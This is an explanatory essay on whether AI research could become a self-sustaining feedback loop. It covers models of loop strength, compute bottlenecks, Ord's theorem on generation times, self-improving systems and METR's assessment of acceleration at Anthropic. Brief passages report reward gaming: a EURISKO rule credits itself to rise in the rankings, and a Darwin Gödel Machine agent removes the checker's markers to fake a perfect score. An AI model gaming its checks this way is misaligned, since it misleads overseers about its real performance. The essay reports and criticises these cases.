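The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That works out to a productivity gain of about 9% per point and a loop strength of 0.56. To reach the threshold, research would have needed to become almost twelve times as productive.

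Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and it is sensitive to its inputs. The table keeps research effort growing threefold a year and repeats the calculation with other estimates they cite, including an early-2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Gain in research productivity from AI | Loop strength (threshold is 1) |
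|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 times | 0.56 |
| 3 times | 2 times | 0.28 |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 0.14 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 1.18 |

If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one of their sources estimates, the loop may already be strong enough. But they think the fourfold gain in productivity is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker. They may also have underestimated how fast research effort is growing, in which case the returns to research are lower than they calculated. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown a hundredfold in six months.

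The strength of the loop also changes over time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They think the loop is getting stronger, so a strength below one today does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Whitfill and Cunningham write in the METR note that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

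A loop could also pass the threshold and then fall back below it, which the paper calls a growth spurt. A bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described could cause this. If a training process has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the whole process can never become more than twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast.

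Revenue could add to the loop, because more capable AI earns money that pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. In the version of the model that includes this effect, a software loop with a strength of 0.56 would need another 0.44 from the economic loops to sustain itself. The economic loops would work more slowly, because companies have to raise money and build data centres first.

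Shortages of people, data or compute could weaken the loop. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

### Naam's calculation

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, but he does not expect an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) drew on Cunningham and colleagues' model and concluded that the loop is roughly five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, which corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2.

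Eth and Davidson's estimates of the returns to research cannot explain Naam's low figure. Even at 0.5, the bottom of their range, a fully automated loop would need to be only twice as strong. Unless Naam's returns are far below that range, most of the difference must come from how much research effort rises when AI improves. Eth and Davidson assume that AI does all the research, so doubling its efficiency doubles the effort. Naam judges the current loop, in which people and experiments still supply much of the effort. If the returns to research are 1, his result implies that doubling the efficiency of AI software raises research effort by only 7% to 15%.

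Two calculations from the paper's inputs can give a figure like Naam's. The first uses the METR survey's lowest estimate of the productivity gain, 1.4 times, which gives a loop strength of 0.14. The second uses company spending. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the share spent on running AI researchers reflects how much more research it would get by running more of them. Multiplying this share by 0.15 to 0.3, to account for AI getting better rather than more numerous, shows how strongly research effort responds to AI capability.

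| Share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.49 to 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.98 to 1.95 |

A share of 10% reproduces Naam's range almost exactly, and a share of 100% puts the loop in the upper part of Eth and Davidson's range. The AI companies have not published the real share. The estimate of 0.15 to 0.3 is also uncertain because it combines results from two older studies of different tasks and models.

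Naam could therefore be right about the loop in 2026, and Eth and Davidson could be right about a later, fully automated one. They disagree about how much more of the research AI will take over, and whether something else will then hold the research back. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he calls for better data.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons for doubting that the loop will strengthen quickly. Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, and that faster progress would need exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating, but METR has since disputed this in Anthropic's case.

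The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. According to Smith, they found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because β can be above zero and still smaller than λ.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the loop to strengthen suddenly. According to Smith, he argues that in every field where AI could practise thousands of times and check its answers, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years, and that AI research is such a field. But some AI research is easier to check than the rest, and Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where checking is easy, as in making a model run faster, than where it is hard, as in designing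 a new kind of network. If the hard-to-check work is also essential, AI could master most of the research and still produce only a growth spurt.

### Why efficiency is not intelligence

When efficiency doubles ten times in the Jones equation with AI labour, the same chips can run 1,024 times as many AI researchers, but each is no more intelligent than before. Ord therefore calls this an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion". This approach lets economists avoid measuring intelligence, but it leaves out the increase in intelligence that Good and Vinge were mainly writing about.

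Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent and would presumably choose whatever mixture of the two helped most. The bound holds only if the rest of the model is right. If copies of one system duplicate one another's work more than human researchers do, λ is lower than the historical data suggest, and even the labour explosion might fail.

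Eth and Davidson try to account for gains in intelligence by converting them into doublings of software. They count a new ability as one doubling if it increases the AI's total intellectual output as much as doubling its efficiency would. This works well when quantity can replace quality. If a better programmer finishes in an hour what two ordinary ones would, the gain is equivalent to one doubling. But one exceptional mind might solve problems that no number of ordinary researchers could. The model could not represent that gain in intelligence, because no number of extra copies would be equivalent to it.

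Cunningham and colleagues include capability directly, through an index of benchmark scores. This lets them measure part of the loop, but the index covers only what the benchmarks test. One version of their model therefore separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow abilities feed back into the loop, so software could improve faster and faster while AI gained much less at work that is hard to check. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, though an AI working only on benchmarks might also discover a way for models to learn new tasks from much less experience.

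## Limits from computing power and from the length of each cycle, 2025 and 2026

The growth equation behind most models of the feedback loop leaves out two practical limits. Researchers have to share a limited number of chips to test their ideas, and they have to wait for their experiments to finish. The equation includes the number of researchers but not the number of chips, so a laboratory in the model could keep speeding up just by adding researchers. It also treats progress as continuous, so each small improvement starts helping with the next one immediately.

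Experiments use most of the compute that goes into AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experimental training that did not directly shape any public product.

### How far researchers can replace chips

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to chips. A laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will use four times as much compute per researcher if the elasticity is 2, but only 1.4 times as much if it is 0.5. If the elasticity is zero, the ratio will not change, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, as each taxi needs one driver.

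If the elasticity is above one, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below one, the fixed supply of chips limits how fast research can go. The table shows how many times faster research would go if a laboratory added researchers but no chips. The calculation starts with both inputs equally important and does not account for duplicated work or the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

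| Growth in researchers | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.71 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The research group Epoch AI argued that a software-only explosion could fizzle out early, in a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch used one estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery in American manufacturing, about 0.7. At that elasticity, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold, and progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find.

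### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They gathered 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and research compute. They then looked at how research compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to staff. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that research staff can easily substitute for compute.

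But larger models may need larger experiments, because an idea that works in a small model can fail in a big one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, counting how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. This time they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments rises too.

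The two results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Over the decade, the companies shifted their spending from staff to compute. Each unit of compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, so they seemed to be replacing an expensive input with a cheap one. But their largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near that size rose faster than wages. By that measure, the companies were spending a growing share of their budgets on something that was becoming more expensive, probably because they couldn't do without it.

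If the elasticity is above one, an explosion still requires only that λ, the benefit of extra researchers, exceed β, the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If it is below one, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that each idea makes the next one easier to find. A fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

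The data are too weak to show which elasticity is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That fits badly with the estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute. A wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The assumption is especially risky for the result near zero, because a constant ratio implies that each company could run the same number of large experiments every year. The higher result is also fragile, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently.

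Compute could prevent an explosion even if the elasticity were exactly one, a value at which there is no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute. Adding researchers without adding compute would then bring only a third of the usual benefit. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the returns to research were between 1.2 and 1.9, above the threshold of one. Dividing them by three gives 0.4 to 0.6, which is below it. Eth and Davidson had only halved their own estimate to allow for fixed compute.

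Better evidence would require experiments on research itself. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each achieves. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 results inconclusive. They would also vary the amount of labour, perhaps using AI researchers to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

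### Getting more from each experiment

The Forethought essay argues that figures from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. The studies behind them typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of having more able ones. In a survey the essay cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The median guess was six times.

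Its best argument is that chips matter to research only because they run experiments. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that these experiments grow as the models do. But training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. Forethought points out that progress in algorithms should have slowed if these experiments were essential. Chan and colleagues add that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests.

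This is good evidence that large experiments aren't strictly necessary, but it doesn't show that progress would continue without more compute. Some improvements bring large gains only in large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes these "scale-dependent innovations" as a possible bottleneck, though it calls the evidence shaky. If much of the past progress came from such innovations, it depended on training runs growing, and progress might stop if the runs no longer grew.

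Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that spending on compute also produces better algorithms and that a software-only singularity is impossible. In their model, METR's time horizon for AI tasks then grows in proportion to compute. Both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, as the model requires. But because they grew together, we can't tell from the record what would happen if compute stopped growing and research continued.

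*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly tested whether AI can learn more from each experiment than people do. On each of eight research tasks, a model proposed experiments, a separate AI coder ran them on a single chip, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of chip time. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions. The best human attempt on each task needed, on average, 2.3 times as much compute as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

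A laboratory whose AI researchers needed half as much compute for each result would in effect have twice as much compute for experiments. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that fit on one chip and have quick, clear scores. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. None of the models' 540 final submissions they examined had a component new to the research literature. The models seem to be getting much quicker at combining and adapting known methods, which may help less with experiments that use thousands of chips.

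A model could also save some compute by predicting the results of experiments instead of running them. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the description of an experiment, along with earlier results from the same project, and asked them to predict its score. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a simple guess and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. At the current rate, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. They are improving much more slowly at predicting results than at choosing experiments.

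Forethought's essay estimates that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of compute would make little difference until AI supplied thousands of times as much research labour as people do. The essay gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, and describes these figures as very tentative.

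AI researchers also need chips to run on. In Tadepalli's model (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026), an explosion requires AI to improve fast enough in two ways. It has to learn to do a growing share of research tasks, and it has to become efficient enough for a fixed stock of chips to supply workers for all of them. In simulations based on recent progress, an explosion occurred 49% of the time, and efficiency was usually the weaker of the two. Tadepalli deliberately left out the compute needed for experiments and training. Because the result was so close to even, including that compute could easily make an explosion unlikely, unless researchers could substitute well for it.

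### From Solomonoff's four years to Ord's theorem

Even with unlimited chips, researchers would have to wait for results, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill illustrate this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Infinitely many copies of him could not make infinite progress in five minutes, although the growth equation implies that they could.

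Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, in which AI systems make computers faster and each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last, sets no minimum time for a doubling either. If the first doubling takes two years, speed becomes infinite after four. Hans Moravec later found that speed would still become infinite in a finite time if it grew more slowly than exponentially from one generation to the next, with the tenth generation 100 times as fast as the first and the hundredth 10,000 times as fast.

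By the tenth doubling, the researchers in Solomonoff's model would have to design, make and install a new generation of computers in less than a day and a half. The table compares his model with one in which every doubling takes at least three months.

| Doubling | Length with no minimum | Completed after | Length with a three-month minimum | Completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 24 months | 2 years | 24 months |
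| 2nd | 1 year | 36 months | 1 year | 36 months |
| 4th | 3 months | 45 months | 3 months | 45 months |
| 5th | 6.5 weeks | 46.5 months | 3 months | 48 months |
| 10th | 1.4 days | just under 48 months | 3 months | 63 months |
| 20th | 2 minutes | just under 48 months | 3 months | 93 months |

With the minimum cycle length, computers are 32 times as fast after four years, when their speed would become infinite in Solomonoff's original model. Their speed then increases 16-fold every year. This exponential growth is extremely rapid, but speed remains finite at every date.

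In August 2026, Ord published a theorem that covers all such cases. He calls the time needed to go once round the feedback loop the generation time. Growth has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in capability add up without limit.

If only finitely many generations fit before a given date, each with a finite gain, capability at that date is finite. Suppose instead that the generations last a year, six months, three months and so on, so that infinitely many fit into two years. A gain of one point per generation is then enough for a singularity. But if the gains are half a point, a quarter, an eighth and so on, capability never rises by more than one point in total.

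Generation times can shrink towards zero and still be too long for a singularity, because their total can grow without limit. This happens if they last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on. One of Ord's examples combines these generation times with enormous gains. Capability starts at 1, reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after just over two years is a number with 620 digits, but there is still no singularity. In another example, the gains are small and shrinking, but the generation times fall slightly faster than in the first example. This produces a singularity, although it takes about a century if the first generation lasts a year.

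The growth equation does not show this distinction because it has no separate generations. It produces a singularity whenever λ is greater than β. In the earlier example, returns to research of 1.5 led to a singularity in just under four years, but that singularity disappears if every cycle has a minimum length. Doubling times can also obscure the distinction. Suppose each generation takes a year, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then to three, but ten years still contain only ten generations.

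### How short a cycle could become

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. A feedback loop in AI research can take decades (a new way of making chips), months (better training methods) or seconds (changes to the software through which a model works). The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out unless the slower parts improve as well.

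Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, who found no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress. Developers can partly work around them by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, or by training more efficiently. If training became eight times as efficient, a three-month run would take about eleven days, but a developer who used the saving to finish sooner could not also use it to train a more capable model. In their earlier Forethought report, Eth and Davidson also thought such workarounds were plausible.

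If each generation improves AI by the same percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the cycles get shorter, so the growth rate rises. Growth is super-exponential.
3. The cycles approach their minimum length. Growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
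4. AI approaches some upper limit, and progress levels off.

Growth in the third phase depends on how much each generation gains over the last. It would become linear if each generation added a fixed amount. If the percentage gain kept rising from one generation to the next, growth would stay super-exponential despite the minimum, though still without a singularity.

Ord's theorem makes a mathematical singularity much less plausible, since a minimum cycle length of even one second would rule it out, but it does little to make very rapid change less likely. Suppose each generation is 50% more capable than the last, and the cycle shortens from a year to a month. Capability would then grow about 130-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold. That would be fast enough for the event Vinge had in mind, which never required anything to become infinite.

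Forecasts depend much more on the minimum length of a training cycle than on the fact that a minimum exists. The Forethought essay's definition of a software explosion requires effective training compute to increase 100,000-fold within a year. If AI researchers became more productive only when a new model finished training, and this happened every three months, each generation would have to increase effective training compute roughly 18-fold. With a new model every month, a 2.6-fold increase per generation would be enough.

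Ord warns that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from growth over a limited period, because whether one occurs depends on how the gains and generation times behave later. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be super-exponential, but continuing that pattern would never produce a singularity. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

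## Self-improving programs and measurements at AI companies, up to late 2026

Models of the feedback loop depend on numbers that can come only from real systems. Programmers have been trying to write self-improving programs since the 1970s. More recently, AI companies have begun to measure how much their models help to build the next ones, and outsiders have begun to check the results.

### EURISKO and the Gödel machine

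The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO at Stanford around 1980. His earlier program AM had explored elementary mathematics with a fixed set of rules of thumb, and it eventually ran out of interesting results. Lenat concluded that a program also had to discover new rules. EURISKO stored its rules in the same form as everything else it worked on, so a rule could alter another rule or itself. In 1981 Lenat won a national tournament of a space-battle game with a fleet that EURISKO had helped to design. He won again the next year under changed rules.

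Lenat himself reviewed EURISKO's results and threw out the bad ones, and he credited himself with about 60% of the victory. The program scored its rules by how useful they had been, and one new rule rose almost to the top by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. The improvements eventually petered out, and by the mid-1980s Lenat had moved on to a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

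Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is a design on paper for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements. It may do so only after proving that the rewrite will bring better results than searching for longer. The proof guards against harmful changes as long as its assumptions about the world are right. But programmers can seldom prove that a change to a complicated program will help, so they usually run the changed program to find out.

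### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI dropped the demand for proof. Their Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests each change it makes to coding agents, which are fairly short programs that let a language model read files, edit them and run commands.

1. The system picks a "parent" from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
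2. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were sensible but ordinary, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

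Zhang's team also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its gains tapered off sooner, which is some evidence that the improved agents had become better at improving agents. When the team dropped the archive and always built on the newest agent, progress was worse still, because one bad change could harm every later agent.

The language model never changed, and people set the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents, so the system could improve only how the agent used the model. In Yudkowsky's comparison with Fermi's pile, gains like these correspond to the prompt neutrons, because they take effect without a new training run. They raised the agent's score to 50%, still below the best commercial agents of the time, and Zhang's team left open whether a longer run would have raised it further. A run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

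The machine cheated much as EURISKO had. Zhang's team asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the checking program relied on.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, improves programs other than itself. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. Google's Gemini models then propose edits. The system scores each new program, keeps the promising ones in a database and includes some of them in later prompts to the models.

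AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, which applied Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice, needed 49. DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer for about three quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth.

Some of AlphaEvolve's results fed back into AI development. A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made an important part of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Gemini had therefore helped to speed up its own training, but only slightly. A 1% reduction shortens a three-month training run by about a day, and halving the run would take 69 such reductions in a row. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said the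 feedback loop for improving AlphaEvolve took months.

The system works only on problems where a program can score the answer. People choose the problem and write the scoring function, and writing a good one may take more insight than making the edits that follow.

### The claim that every attempt levels off

At the end of 2025, Mohamed El Louadi of the Higher Institute of Management in Tunis wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) that every experiment designed to test self-improvement had produced "modest gains over one or two cycles" and then levelled off. He added that people had conceived every major architectural advance from 2023 to 2025, and that no inflection point had appeared in the curves of AI progress.

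El Louadi's main example is OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. He notes that their gains level off after a few extra reasoning steps, but this does not fit the claim, because a model that thinks longer about one question is not building a successor. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a better test, and its best agent came from a chain of changes longer than one or two cycles. He is more convincing when he points out that people defined the search space and the measure of success in all these systems.

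El Louadi's charts are weaker evidence than they appear. In one, he calculated the "observed" loss, a measure of prediction error, from the growth of training compute and a standard scaling law. The loss falls smoothly with no acceleration, but it would have done so whatever had happened inside the companies. Another chart shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose from $52 billion to $250 billion. MMLU scores are capped at 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

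He also argued that in a real explosion each improvement would take less effort than the last, but the growth equation does not require that.

A year later, OpenAI has published measurements of its models' actual loss that show a sharp bend, and METR has found signs that AI is speeding up its own development at Anthropic. Both findings require caution, but "no inflection point" no longer accurately describes the data.

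### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most of the evidence about how AI contributes to AI research is inside a few companies. In August 2026 Anthropic gave access to METR, the evaluation group behind the time-horizon measure. According to the Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they do give it free use of their models.

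METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they did not ask to try the unreleased models.

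The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
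| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously would have in nearly two. The lower end of the range would mean hardly any acceleration, so the result depends heavily on how the data are analysed. METR offered two explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores implied, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make a comparison across companies misleading.

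Including unreleased models makes a large difference to whether the pace of AI progress appears to have changed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos class, and otherwise no change of pace. That reading became hard to defend once METR added internal models.

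METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. If the estimate is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. With the figure of 1.4 for all developers, AI would account for about 0.3 of the extra 0.4. METR thought that other factors had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

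AI was not yet making highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, but researchers at Anthropic told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up. The redacted evidence is also inconclusive, since METR says that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations". METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed where they depended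 on hidden material, which is better than a company's word alone. The public still has to trust METR's judgement, especially on the 80%.

Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during the process and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

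Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company described a significant speedup of less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible. From one indicator in the private version, METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when overall progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

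### How much of the work AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extended the trend and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027.

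The share of the work that Claude does differs from the speedup it produces. If the 26% would have taken people 26% of their time, Claude now does it without taking any of their time, and nothing else has changed, the same staff would get through 1.35 times as much work. To become ten times as productive, they would also have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. The extrapolation has a similar weakness, since the last parts of the job to be automated may be the hardest to automate.

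Counts of code, by contrast, can exaggerate gains in productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this increase that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers under any standard economic model. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

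Surveying staff is no more reliable. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research. The sample was small, the answer options were crude, and Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a "no". People also misjudge their own speed. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, yet believed that it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but their users have not necessarily become better at estimating the benefit.

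Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, instead worked backwards from the doubled pace to argue that researchers must have sped up far more than twofold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

Cotra starts from the two sources of progress, better software and more training compute. If each had supplied half of the old pace and compute kept growing as before, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software had supplied two thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. She allows for software improving two to three times as fast.

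Software research needs both people and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speedup, so making software progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that a tenfold increase in labour is needed, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff now report informally.

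The agreement is less impressive than it seems, because the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling and that labour and compute matter equally. With METR's figure of 1.4, and if software supplied half the old pace, software would need to improve only 1.8 times as fast and labour would need to rise about 3.2-fold. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at almost twelvefold, but the staff's twelvefold gain does not show that the loop now sustains itself, because that threshold was for Claude Opus 4.8 and it rises as models become more capable.

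### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI took a different measurement. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the piece that comes next. Perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of options, so a model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely continuations. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity.

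In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. METR researchers fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. Steady growth in compute should have produced a slowdown, because under the usual scaling laws each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before.

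The sevenfold figure is so high largely because the earlier period was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more capable in those years, but mostly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3, for instance, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

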